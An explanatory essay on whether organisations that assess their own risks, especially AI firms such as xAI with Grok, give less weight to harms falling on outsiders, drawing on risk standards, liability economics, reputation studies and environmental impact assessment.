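# How organisations' own risk assessments count harms that fall on outsiders

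## What does it mean to count a harm that falls on an outsider?

A risk assessment is a structured estimate of what an activity might damage, how likely the damage is and how bad it would be. Organisations that build or deploy artificial intelligence (AI) usually make this estimate themselves or pay someone to make it, and use it to decide whether to release a system, which safeguards to add and what to tell regulators. Either way, it is a self-assessment, because the organisation sets the scope, the ratings and the conclusion. Some of the harms it covers would fall on the organisation, such as a fine or a lost contract, and others on people who have no dealings with it. People have long suspected that self-assessments give strangers' harm less weight than the organisation's own. Testing that suspicion requires some agreement on how much weight a harm should get.

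One product can hurt many kinds of people, and Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is an example. An editing feature in Grok, which runs inside the social network X, let users alter photographs of real people with prompts such as "put her in a bikini" (AFP, *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says*, 2026). The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41 percent of the resulting posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, estimated that there were just over three million sexualised images of men, women or children, about 23,000 of them likely to show children.

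The company itself can be harmed. SpaceX, which owns xAI and X, lists investigations, class actions and lost access to certain markets in its *S-1/A*, the prospectus it filed ahead of its stock-market listing. Paying customers can lose features if the company restricts what they bought, and ordinary users of X can come across pictures they never wanted to see.

The people pictured in Grok's images may never have used the product, in which case they have no subscription to cancel. Grok's users worked from ordinary photos that people had posted online, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*. Several plaintiffs allege that the chatbot made naked images from photographs taken of them as children, according to Hutchinson (2026), *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*.

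Further back in the supply chain, image systems depend on workers who label training pictures and review reported ones, some of which are abusive. People who live near data centres may be affected too. In April 2026 the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, sued xAI over 27 gas turbines that power its Colossus 2 data centre near Memphis (Bloomberg Government, *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*, 2026). NAACP members say they are losing sleep, spending less time in their gardens and worrying about their breathing (Bloomberg Government, *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down*). SpaceX replies in its prospectus that it has the permits. In October 2026 a court refused to dismiss the case, according to Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP.

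Future users and the public at large are harder to picture because nobody can name their members. Future users will inherit the defaults and training data that today's developers leave behind. The public loses something when a photograph stops being good evidence that an event happened, or when women post less because of what strangers might do with their pictures.

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people other than those who decide on an activity and gain from it. Factory smoke is the textbook case. The legal scholar Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), points out that risks are often externalities, so without regulation a firm may have no incentive to pay to reduce them. An outsider is anyone who bears a harm from a system without being its owner, customer or user. The term also covers people the harm has not yet reached and society at large.

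Whether someone counts as an outsider depends on their position when the harm occurs, and the line is not always clear. If a stranger uses Grok to undress a woman in a photo, she may have an X account, but she is an outsider for that harm because nothing she did as a user caused it. Labelling workers have a contract, and where they can demand more money for unpleasant work, the company's costs reflect part of the harm to them. Future users will one day be customers, but for now they can neither complain nor leave.

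### The steps of a risk process

Most large organisations follow some version of the sequence in *Risk management* (2018), the International Organization for Standardization's standard ISO 31000. The team sets the scope, the context and the criteria for judging risks. It identifies risks, analyses them and evaluates them against the criteria. It then chooses a treatment, monitors the result and keeps a record, consulting interested parties throughout. In practice a manager also has to approve the assessment. An organisation can mishandle a harm to an outsider at any of these points, in three distinct ways.

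Omission, where the assessor does not consider the harm at all, usually starts with the scope of the assessment. If a team leaves a product out of scope, careful work at later steps does not help the people the product affects. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess and mitigate the systemic risks of their services, roughly the large-scale risks to the public. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that X has published three annual reports under the law and that none of them mentions Grok. The paper examines the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and mitigated the risks, and required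 an ad hoc risk assessment (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*).

A team can also omit harms because of the categories it uses to list them. Vergnolle found that X's reports treat the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling minors' access to the platform. That category covers children who log on, but not obviously a child whose photograph somebody else uploads. Lawmakers can create the same bias. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, is investigating, among other things, whether X assessed the risk of people in the UK *seeing* illegal content. Removing such content also helps the person depicted, but an assessor who starts from viewers will tend to count views, and the person depicted may be gravely harmed even if only one classmate sees the picture.

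The assessor then rates the harm. Formal risk analysis multiplies the probability of an event by the measurable harm it would cause, so, as Kaminski notes, harms that are easy to quantify often take precedence over those that are not. The typical failure at this step is to rate a harm's likelihood or severity lower than the evidence supports. In one of its reports, X classed the dissemination of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item", on the grounds that its controls were managing it. Vergnolle calls the gap between that rating and events on the platform striking. But the rating assumed that the controls worked, so whether it was too low when X made it depends on what X could have known then about how effective they were and how Grok would change the risks they had to manage.

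A severity scale can leave out harm to outsiders by measuring only the consequences for the company. Suppose a company's five-point scale runs from "negligible cost" to "loss of operating licence". A degrading image of someone who will never sue correctly scores one out of five on that scale. The score reflects the risk of a lawsuit but not the injury to the person depicted, so the assessment omits that injury even though the words "non-consensual imagery" appear in it.

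Once a team has rated a risk, the organisation compares it with what it will tolerate. eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *ISO 31000:2018* describes this step, risk evaluation, as applying the organisation's criteria to settle a risk's scale, significance and priority. Here the organisation can still give a fairly described harm less weight because it falls on somebody else, which is discounting in the decision. Suppose a company correctly estimates the expected harm to people depicted at $10 million, and a filter that would prevent all of it would cost $4 million in lost usage. The company rejects the filter, but in the same month it spends $4 million on a backup system that averts $5 million of its own expected losses. Its choices imply that it will pay at least 80 cents to avert a dollar of its own losses but less than 40 cents to avert a dollar of strangers' losses.

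A company's choice of mitigation can also discount harm to outsiders. In January 2026 xAI restricted Grok's image editing by blocking users in jurisdictions where generating sexualised images of people is illegal, according to To Vima's *EU launches probe into Musk's Grok AI over illegal content*. This restriction follows the company's legal exposure, but the person in a picture suffers much the same harm wherever the user who made it is located. A company that weighed only its own losses would choose this restriction, though so might one that was rushing to comply with the clearest legal prohibitions first.

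At sign-off, an executive accepts whatever risk remains, but seldom writes down how much harm to outsiders was accepted for how much revenue. The organisation then records the risk, often in a risk register, which is a running list of risks with their ratings and owners. It may keep more than one version. If a team rates a harm fairly in the internal register but publishes a milder rating, the internal register is evidence that the company knew the public document understated the harm.

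A longer checklist can fix an omission, and better evidence or a rater with no stake in the outcome can correct an understatement. These remedies do little about discounting, because the risk assessment already records the harm accurately.

### Risk to the organisation and risk to people

Part of the difficulty is that professionals use "risk" in two senses, and a harm that is large in one sense can barely count in the other.

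General risk management assesses risk from the organisation's point of view. In the introduction to an earlier edition of ISO 31000, ISO defined risk as the effect that uncertainty has "on an organization's objectives". COSO, a committee of five American accounting and finance associations whose framework many boards use, likewise defines risk as the possibility that events will affect the achievement of strategy and business objectives. In both frameworks the effect may be good as well as bad, so an assessment of a racy feature can list the extra subscribers it attracts alongside the fines.

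Neither framework forbids concern for outsiders. A hospital or a water company may list public safety among its objectives, and ISO recommends consulting stakeholders, a term that includes people a decision affects. But harm to outsiders counts through its effect on the organisation's objectives, which the organisation sets itself. If a company's working objectives are growth and solvency, its risk team can follow the standard and still treat a stranger's injury only as a possible source of bad publicity.

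The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) set out, without binding force, what companies owe to the people their business affects. They define a human rights risk as a risk that a company's operations pose to people, and treat any danger to the company from being involved as a separate matter. Companies may assess these risks as part of their ordinary risk management, provided that they go beyond the risks to the company itself.

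The ranking also differs, because under the principles a company that cannot deal with every harm at once starts with the most severe. Severity has three parts. Scale is how grave the harm is, scope is how many people it affects or will affect, and irremediability is how hard it would be to restore those people to the position they were in before. The harm from a sexualised image of a child is hard to remedy, for example, because nobody can recall the copies. Probability can help to set the order in some circumstances, but it does not count equally with severity, as it would if the two were simply multiplied.

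Three events at a company like xAI look quite different in the two senses:

| Event | As a risk to the company | As a risk to people |
|---|---|---|
| A user makes Grok undress a stranger | Inquiries, lawsuits, lost markets, according to SpaceX | Humiliation and fear for the person shown; copies that may circulate for years |
| Gas turbines run near homes | A court order or a lost permit cuts power to the data centre, according to SpaceX | Lost sleep and worry about breathing, as neighbours allege in the suit that Bloomberg Government covered |
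| The paid service fails for an afternoon | Lost revenue and annoyed subscribers | Inconvenience |

The failed service ranks last by the right-hand column, but by the middle column it may well rank above an image whose victim has no lawyer.

Accountants make the same distinction using materiality, the test of whether a fact is important enough to report. Under single materiality, also called financial materiality, a company reports what a reasonable investor would want to know. Under double materiality, it also reports its significant effects on people and the environment, even if they don't affect its finances. The EU based its 2022 Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive on double materiality. The reporting standards it adopted in 2023 judge the severity of a harm by its scale, its scope and how hard it is to remedy, as the UN principles do.

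The SpaceX prospectus is a pure example of single materiality. SpaceX tells investors that Grok's "Spicy" image mode brings heightened risks, including potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery, then lists regulatory scrutiny, litigation and limits on its ability to make money from the product. It also acknowledges that rocket accidents could injure or kill people, and gives the result as "substantial losses, including reputational harm and legal liability". The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) explains that US securities law requires companies to disclose such risk factors so that investors know the pitfalls. Because the prospectus is written for shareholders, it would leave outsiders' injuries uncounted even if SpaceX cared about them a great deal.

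The two meanings overlap, since harm to outsiders sometimes harms the company too. By December 2025 SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about Grok's sexualised images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (2026). Some harms to outsiders affect the company more than others, so a company assessing its own risks has different incentives for different harms.

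Confusion between the two meanings also explains some disputes about impact assessments, which are meant to cover what a system may do to people and their surroundings. Kaminski traces these assessments to public disclosure as required by American environmental law, a weaker form of licensing by a central regulator, and companies' private risk management. Lawmakers often fail to specify which of the three they intend. A company can then submit a competent account of the risks to itself that critics who expected public disclosure will find evasive. She adds that when a law leaves companies to define broad terms such as "fairness", they may define the harms in ways that favour their own interests.

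### What evidence would show underweighting

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether self-assessors really do short-change outsiders, and all of them have weaknesses.

The simplest check on a company's rating of a harm is to have someone independent rate the same harm. If outside raters, working from the same facts, regularly rate a harm higher than the company did, the company should explain why. But independent raters also disagree with each other, so a lower figure from the company is weak evidence of a problem unless it falls outside the range of honest disagreement. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate both counted sexualized images made by Grok, and their totals differed by more than a million, largely because the newspaper counted conservatively and included only images of women. The Center scaled up from a sample of 20,000 images to an estimated 4.6 million,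 according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, so its figure of 23,000 images of children rests on about a hundred images in the sample. AFP noted that the Center did not say how many of the images lacked consent, although lack of consent is much of the harm to the adults shown.

Later outcomes are a stricter test of a risk assessment, but they take time to arrive. One bad event proves little, because a risk correctly rated at one in twenty will still happen one time in twenty. A series of forecasts that all turn out too low is stronger evidence that the assessor underestimates risk. The test also requires that the product has not changed since the assessment. A platform that was fairly safe when its owner rated it may no longer be so once somebody adds an image editor.

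Comparing a company's private records with what it published can show what it knew. These records are the best way to tell an honest error from a deliberate understatement, and they may be the only evidence that a company gave harm to outsiders less weight when making a decision. Outsiders mostly see them through lawsuits, leaks and official inquiries, which happen where something has already gone wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often companies understate or discount harms.

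A harm to outsiders that turns out larger than forecast does not by itself show that an organisation counts outsiders' harms less fully than its own. People who plan projects are often too optimistic about everything, including their own budgets, and new technology also surprises its makers in ways that cost them money. The low forecast may therefore reflect general optimism. Testing for unequal treatment requires comparing forecasts of harms that cost the organisation money with forecasts of harms that do not.

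Suppose a company forecasts $1 million of losses to itself and $1 million of harm to outsiders. If each turns out to be $2 million, the company forecast badly but showed no bias against outsiders. If its own losses come to $2 million and the harm to outsiders comes to $8 million, it foresaw half of its own losses but only an eighth of the harm to outsiders. A repeated gap like this would suggest that the company's ratings systematically underweight harm to outsiders. To test for omissions, one can check whether the company also overlooked equally obscure dangers to itself. To test for discounting, one can compare what it pays to avoid a dollar of its own losses with what it pays to avoid a dollar of harm to outsiders.

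Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, compared with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter. Such a small team suggests neglect. To judge whether xAI neglected harms to outsiders more than harms to itself, we would also need to know how many people it employed over the same months to prevent outages, payment fraud or the theft of its models.

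Even a clear gap between how a company rates its own losses and how it rates harm to outsiders has more than one possible cause. The company sees its own losses in invoices and resignations, but it may never hear about harm to strangers, so its staff could underrate that harm because they don't know about it. The outsiders would be no better off, but better information would help in a way that it would not if the staff knew about the harm and ignored it. One way to separate these explanations is to compare ratings of the same harm when different parties pay for it, either before and after a new liability law or in neighbouring jurisdictions with different rules. If ratings rise when only the company's liability has changed, ignorance is a weaker explanation, although a new law may also prompt a company to investigate the harm.

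The documents also have to be comparable. Risk factors in a prospectus help protect a company against later legal liability, as The Star notes, so its lawyers have a reason to list every danger to the business they can think of. A company has the opposite incentive when it reports to a safety regulator, because an admission can lead to an enforcement case. Comparing the two documents would make almost any company look more worried about itself than about other people. A fair test takes harms to the company and harms to outsiders from the same register, rated by the same team for the same readers.

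## Why might an organisation that grades itself give outsiders' harms less weight?

The simplest explanation is financial. An organisation that pays the whole cost of a safeguard but only part of the cost of an accident has reason to buy too few safeguards, even if nobody in the organisation is dishonest.

For example, a company might sell tenant-screening software to landlords. The software might match applicants with other people's criminal records, and a large failure of this kind would lead landlords to wrongly reject thousands of people. The company would have direct losses, F, such as repair work and refunds to landlords. The applicants, who are outsiders because the landlords buy and use the software, would have losses H. An extra identity check would cost c and reduce the chance of the failure by Δp.

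Counting everyone's losses, the check is worth buying if

Δp(F + H) ≥ c.

Only a fraction of the applicants' losses comes back to the company, through liability, fines, lost trade or reputation. Call that fraction the returned share, λ (lambda). A company that considers only its own finances buys the check if

Δp(F + λH) ≥ c.

If λ is 1, the two tests agree. If λ is 0, the applicants' losses have no effect on the company's choice.

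Suppose the check costs $2 million and cuts the chance of failure from 10 percent to 2 percent, so Δp is 0.08. A failure would cost the company $5 million directly and the applicants $60 million, and λ is 0.1. The expected gain to everyone together is 0.08 × $65 million, or $5.2 million, more than twice the cost of the check. The company's own expected gain is 0.08 × ($5 million + $6 million), or $0.88 million, so it doesn't pay for the check. It would pay if λ were at least 1/3, because a failure would then cost it at least $25 million, and 8 percent of $25 million is $2 million.

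The same gap can lead a company to release a product that it should have dropped. If the software's benefits total $3 million and the company keeps all of it as profit, releasing the software without the check leaves the company $1.9 million ahead after an expected loss of $1.1 million from failure. Counting the applicants' losses raises that expected loss to $6.5 million. With the check, the expected loss and the check's $2 million cost total $3.3 million, so even the safer version would cost more than the $3 million it brings in.

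### When the company cannot pay

Making the company liable for all of the applicants' losses may not change its decision if the losses exceed what it can pay. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that people and companies that cannot pay for all the harm they cause may take too little care and engage in too much risky activity. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000, because they lose $30,000 either way. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

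If the software company can pay applicants at most $15 million on top of its own $5 million loss, the check saves it an expected 0.08 × $20 million, or $1.6 million. It declines the check even though a court would hold it liable for the full $60 million. This depends on the company's wealth relative to the harm, so a rich company can be in the same position if the harm is large enough.

That calculation assumes strict liability, under which the company pays whenever its software causes the harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires, which Shavell found makes the problem less severe. If courts regard the identity check as sufficient care, a company that buys it owes applicants nothing even if the failure still happens. In the example, the company would buy the check if it could pay out at least $16 million, compared with $20 million under strict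 liability.

Insurance could cover losses that exceed a company's assets, but a company with few assets has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, seven-tenths of the premium for full coverage would pay for losses that the injurer would not otherwise bear. Insurance encourages care only if the insurer can see how careful its customer is. An insurer can more easily check whether a utility has installed a safety device than how well the utility trains its operators.

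### From a poor decision to a low rating

The company could accurately record the harm as "$60 million" in its risk register and still decline the check, discounting the harm only in its decision. A low returned share can also distort the assessment itself, starting with the scale the company uses to measure severity.

According to *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026), companies commonly score each AI risk for likelihood and impact and place it on a grid called a risk matrix. In a hypothetical example, the software company scores each from 1 to 5, multiplies the two scores, and blocks release if the result is 12 or more. A 10 percent chance scores 3 for likelihood. For impact, losses of $5 million to $20 million score 3 and losses above $50 million score 5.

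| Losses that the scale measures | Likelihood | Severity | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's: $11 million | 3 | 3 | 9 | Release goes ahead |
| Everyone's: $65 million | 3 | 5 | 15 | Company must fix the problem first |

The probability and the facts are the same in both rows. If the company sets its severity bands as percentages of its own revenue, the same injuries to applicants will also fall into lower bands as the company grows.

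A low returned share also gives a company less incentive to find out how large a harm is. With λ at 0.1, the company would buy the check only if the applicants' losses reached $200 million, whereas for everyone together it is worth buying once those losses reach $20 million. A study that placed the losses between those figures would show that the check is worth buying for everyone together, but it would not change the company's choice. The company therefore has no financial reason to commission the study, and its assessors may sincerely believe that the harm is small because nobody paid to find out.

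The formula can represent all three failures if we add θ (theta), the fraction of the true harm that the assessor records. θ is zero when the harm is omitted and between zero and one when it is understated, while discounting in the decision is represented by λ. If half the harm comes back to the company and the assessment is accurate, the company would value the check at 0.08 × $35 million, or $2.8 million, and buy it. If the assessor records only half the harm, the value falls to $1.6 million and the company declines. A company that bore the whole harm but recorded only a quarter of it would also value the check at $1.6 million and decline, so someone who saw only the refusal could not tell the two companies apart.

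A similar calculation applies to public bodies, though they have no shareholders. A benefits agency pays for a safeguard from its budget, while harm to wrongly rejected claimants affects the agency through appeals, court orders and bad headlines. If rejected claimants rarely appeal, the agency may bear a smaller share of the harm it causes than a company would.

### What makes the returned share small

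The share of outsiders' losses that an organisation ends up paying depends on how the harm is distributed as well as on its size. If 60 applicants lose $1 million each, each has a reason to hire a lawyer. If 600,000 applicants lose $100 each, the total is still $60 million, but hardly anyone would sue alone, so the organisation will never pay most of it unless the law lets them sue as a group.

Many people also never learn who harmed them. An applicant rejected by a landlord may not know that software played a part, let alone which company wrote it. Legal economists call this the disappearing defendant problem. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish it from an injurer's inability to pay. The two can reinforce each other. If only a quarter of such failures ever lead to a judgment, a court would have to award four times the harm, $240 million,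 to make the company expect to pay for all of it. An award that large is much more likely to exceed what the company has.

Delay reduces the share of a harm that the organisation ends up paying for, even if payment is certain. A $60 million payout in 15 years is worth about $14 million today to a company that discounts future costs at 10 percent a year. A manager who expects to change jobs in three years may give it no weight. Harms to future users and to society often arrive late, and they are also hard to trace to one product.

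Competition matters mainly because it can raise the cost of a safeguard. If the identity check delays the launch by a month and a rival takes $3 million of profit in the meantime, the check costs the company $5 million instead of $2 million. The company would then buy the check only if it had to bear at least about 96 percent of the applicants' losses. The check is still worth having for society, because much of the $3 million goes to the rival rather than being lost. Competition could help the applicants if landlords preferred careful suppliers, but a landlord with plenty of applicants has little reason to pay more for a check that protects those he turns away.

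### Errors of judgement and fear of the courtroom

Assessors can also underrate harm without responding to any of these incentives. Murphy and Matthews draw on research in psychology and management to describe several biases. Optimism leads teams to underestimate the chance of failure. Anchoring keeps estimates close to the first number mentioned, even after new evidence arrives. People also look for information that supports what they already believe about a system's safety. Pressure to deploy makes these biases worse, because a higher risk rating can delay the release or require spending on controls. A team may then accept slightly more risk at each review until it has accepted a great deal.

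Those biases can also make an organisation underrate harm to itself. Murphy and Matthews blame poor risk assessment for failures in which companies lost their own money, including $304 million that Zillow lost through its home-pricing algorithm and $440 million that the trading firm Knight Capital lost in an hour. Deployment pressure is more likely to lower estimates of harm to outsiders. A manager who will have to pay for an outage may insist on a realistic estimate of it, but there may be nobody to object when a team underrates harm to strangers.

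Fear of litigation is another reason to leave a harm out of a written risk assessment. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, after passengers in a Chevrolet Malibu were severely burned. *Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) attributes the award partly to the company's analysis of the fire risk and the cost of changing the design.

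Viscusi gave almost 500 people who were eligible for jury service a car-accident case each, varying whether the company had carried out a risk analysis and what kind. Even a sound cost-benefit analysis did not make punitive damages less likely. Penalties were higher when the company placed a higher value on life, as government agencies do, because jurors anchored on the company's figure. In a later pair of experiments, Viscusi (2002) again found that mock jurors punished companies for weighing risk against cost, although the size of the award depended on how the analysis was presented at trial.

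MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, considers the earlier result unsurprising after the outcry over the Pinto, a car for which Ford rejected an $11 safety change based on a benefit-cost analysis. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, criticises related work in which Hastie and Viscusi argued that hindsight makes jurors poor judges of risk. A more important limitation for self-assessment is that the experiments tested jurors, not managers. They give companies a reason to avoid writing down frank estimates but do not show how many companies do so.

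This fear also affects different harms from those that companies neglect because of a low returned share. A company is most afraid to write down a harm when it expects somebody to sue over it. It can describe a thinly spread, untraceable harm to the public quite candidly, because a plaintiff is unlikely to read the document out in court.

### How a legal duty becomes an internal procedure

Lawmakers may try to make up for weak incentives by requiring companies to assess their effects on the public. *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) examines how such a requirement would work inside a company. An algorithmic impact assessment is meant to make the people who build a system consider its social effects while they can still change the design, and to leave a record from which policymakers can learn. Both aims depend on the company's cooperation, because it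 has much of the necessary information and expertise.

Selbst expects companies to reshape the duty to fit their own priorities, a process he calls legal managerialism. The law has to be somewhat vague because nobody can list every harm in advance. Compliance staff must therefore decide what it means in practice, and they tend to describe it in terms their colleagues already use, such as litigation exposure, efficiency and profit. They set up forms, training and review committees. These may work well or achieve little, but managers, and eventually judges, come to treat having them as proof that the company has complied.

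He supports this with research on earlier laws. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that employers talk more about diversity than about discrimination because diversity is easier to justify on business grounds. Ari Waldman, who studied privacy law, found that companies take data security more seriously than consumer privacy because its effect on profits is clearer. Researchers who studied ethics staff at technology companies found that investors pressed them to treat ethics as a way to avoid losses and to adopt only practices that did not hurt profits. Much of this work concerns employees and consumers, who deal with the company directly. The business case for preventing harm to strangers should be even harder to make.

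Selbst argues that technology companies are organised to build products for profit, and that ethics is at best a secondary mission for them. Even a sincere compliance officer can therefore complete every box and still leave out an important harm if no box covers it. Selbst adds that public agencies behave similarly and reinterpret outside demands in terms of their main mission.

Selbst expects early consideration of social effects to be difficult to achieve in the short term, but he thinks policymakers can still learn from the assessment records, even if companies comply only in part.

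### The case for trusting self-assessors

Defenders of self-assessment can point to the same expertise. The engineers who built the software know which records it matches badly and how much the identity check would help. An independent assessor with no stake in the result might guess that the check would cut the chance of failure only from 10 percent to 8 percent. The assessor would then estimate the expected gain to everyone at $1.3 million and reject a check that was worth buying. Self-assessment is worse than independent assessment only if the builders' bias does more damage than the independent assessor's lack of knowledge.

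A safeguard often protects the company, its customers and outsiders at once. If a failure would cost the screening company $25 million directly, perhaps because landlords would cancel their contracts, the company would buy the check even if λ were zero and it gave no weight to harm to applicants. The check would still protect them. General improvements in accuracy and security may often work this way, so the model's pessimistic conclusion applies mainly to harms that fall only on outsiders.

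The returned share, λ, can also be high. Landlords might fear being sued for turning away the wrong people and demand a guarantee from their supplier. Engineers might refuse to work on a product they consider unfair. Punitive damages can push λ above 1, and a company that considers only its own finances would then take more care than the harm justifies.

Selbst also cites evidence that some companies do more than the law requires. Pulp mills, for example, have spent heavily on controlling foul smells though no law required it. Some companies want to get ahead of regulation they expect, and others want to keep the goodwill of people nearby. Leaders who care about an issue for its own sake also make a difference, and practitioners say that work on AI fairness often begins with a few passionate individuals. Other companies may then copy a respected leader, or hire people trained in the same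 professional standards. These influences can improve assessments even without a financial return. But in a study of American trucking that Selbst cites, social pressure had little effect where competition was fierce, and companies with large fleets and well-known names were more likely to go beyond the rules.

Reputation is probably the most common reason for optimism that an organisation will count harms to outsiders. Researchers make a rough estimate of the harm to a company's reputation by subtracting the penalties it faces from the fall in its market value. In *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, which covers companies that misstated their accounts, the reputational loss is more than 7.5 times the legal penalty, but the victims were investors, whom a company needs.

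In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015) compared how share prices reacted to misconduct that harmed different kinds of victims. They used British enforcement announcements from 2001 to January 2011, when regulators normally said nothing in public until they had finished a case and set the penalty, which made it easier to separate the market's reaction from earlier rumours. From 341 cases they selected those involving listed companies, then removed any with leaks, unclear compensation or other confounding news, which left about 40. On average, reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines, but they were confined to misconduct that hurt customers or investors. When the victims were third parties, such as other market participants or people harmed by money laundering, the announcement had no effect on the share price.

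Customers and investors who learn that a company cheated people like them will demand better terms or leave. They have less reason to do so if it cheated strangers, so the company may give outsiders' harms less weight. Shavell's textbook *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* also distinguishes companies whose victims are strangers from those whose victims are customers.

Studies of pollution find a similar result outside finance. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value, but the losses were about the size of their legal penalties, so little of the loss could be attributed to reputation. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. Legal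 penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the companies' market value.

These studies seriously weaken the argument from reputation where strangers are concerned, but they do not refute it. They cover only violations that regulators punished, so any violations prevented by fear of disgrace would not appear in the data. The share prices studied were those of banks, brokers and polluters, and a consumer technology company may lose more from a scandal about children's photographs. The studies also do not measure λ directly, because they compare a company's losses with its penalties and not with the harm it did. The pollution results support another part of the defence, since they show that legal penalties reach shareholders. They also mean that λ for a stranger's injury depends heavily on whether the law penalises it and by how much.

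### What the records should show

If organisations give a harm less weight when little of its cost returns to them, we would expect them to forecast their own costs more accurately than the harm they do to outsiders. Among harms to outsiders, we would expect their ratings to be most accurate for injuries that are sudden, concentrated and easy to trace, and least accurate for those that are slow and widely spread. We would also expect them to give more attention to harms that customers share than to equally serious harms that fall on outsiders alone. General optimism about risk would not lead us to expect any of these differences.

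If a new law makes a harm expensive for the company, the returned-share model predicts that the company will investigate the harm more and rate it higher. The explanation based on fear of juries predicts that the company's written assessments will become vaguer, with fewer numbers, just as it starts to spend more on prevention.

Selbst's account would be right if organisations answered every question the rules required but seldom changed a design as a result, and if their assessments usually left out harms that no rule mentioned. Internal files should also contain a realistic estimate and a decision not to act if a company knew about the harm but gave it little weight, but no estimate if the company had little reason to investigate.

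Defenders of self-assessment should expect builders' forecasts to be more accurate than those of independent assessors who know less about the system, and to be too high about as often as too low. They should also expect well-known, wealthy companies to rate visible harms to strangers about as severely as independent experts do. If this were also true of obscure companies and of harms that nobody can trace, the share of harm that comes back to the organisation would matter much less than the model implies.

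## What does environmental impact assessment show about builders who assess their own projects?

Builders of mines, dams and roads have assessed harm to outsiders for much longer than AI companies have. An environmental impact assessment is a study of what a proposed project may do to its surroundings. The builder or a public agency completes it before the government decides whether to allow the project. The people at risk might fish downstream of a mine or live beside a new road. Years later, researchers can return to the river or the road and check whether the forecast was right.

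Environmental impact assessment began in the United States with the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970 (Schiff and Yates, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*). The Act requires a federal agency to prepare a detailed report, called an environmental impact statement, when an action it plans to take could have significant environmental effects. The usual rationale, according to Ortolano and Shepard (1995), is that having to produce and circulate this information forces a "hard look" at what a project will do.

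NEPA requires agencies to examine a project's environmental effects but does not dictate their decision. In a passage quoted by the law firm Rieders Travis, the Supreme Court says an agency need not "weigh environmental consequences in any particular way". NEPA is a remedy for omitting or understating harm, but unless some other law forbids it, an agency can describe the harm to a project's neighbours accurately, give it little weight and approve the project.

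### From screening to follow-up

Suppose a company wants to dig a copper mine above a river. The government first decides whether the mine needs an assessment, a step called screening. In the United States, an agency may write a short environmental assessment, which leads either to a full environmental impact statement or to a finding of no significant impact. According to *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review* (Waters, 2026), the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) affects more than 100,000 federal actions a year, but only a small share need the full statement.

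British Columbia uses a list of project types to decide which projects automatically need an assessment. West Coast Environmental Law (2019), a Canadian legal group, pointed out that logging and upstream oil and gas extraction were not on the list, so even very large operations of either kind would never automatically trigger one. The government is responsible for such omissions, and more honest builders would not fix them.

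If the mine needs an assessment, the next step is scoping, in which the assessors choose what area to study, how many years ahead to look, and which "valued components" to cover, such as the river's trout or a town's drinking water. They predict what the mine would do to each one and propose mitigation, such as a plant to treat dirty water. Then they decide whether the harm they expect to remain is large enough to matter, a step called the significance determination. In *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally*, Singh, Lerner and colleagues (2020) call this arguably the "bottom line" of the document, because it gives officials a final account of the harm to weigh against the project's benefits.

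Follow-up means monitoring a project after approval and acting on the results. Pinto, Morrison-Saunders and colleagues, in *Distilling and applying criteria for best practice EIA follow-up*, regard it as essential but cite frequent criticism that builders and regulators largely neglect it. Academics have audited many predictions for research purposes, but each audit used its own method and the results did not feed back into the official process.

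Under NEPA, the federal agency is responsible for the environmental impact statement. An agency that builds a road therefore assesses its own project, while one that licenses a private pipeline assesses someone else's project but still judges the effects of its own decision. Elsewhere the law usually puts the duty on the developer, according to the environmental magazine Ensia (2018). In British Columbia, for instance, the document is a self-assessment because the builder normally hires and pays the consultants who write it. A regulator then reviews it. None of the audits below could compare a self-assessment with one that somebody else had paid for, a comparison researchers did make in an experiment on auditors of Indian factories.

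### How a large harm becomes insignificant

Assessors have a lot of freedom to decide which impacts are significant. Wood (2008) argued that the potential for distortion is nowhere greater than in the language and criteria they use to decide this. Horvath, an assessment practitioner, expressed continuing surprise at a conference that so many colleagues failed to explain how they had determined significance.

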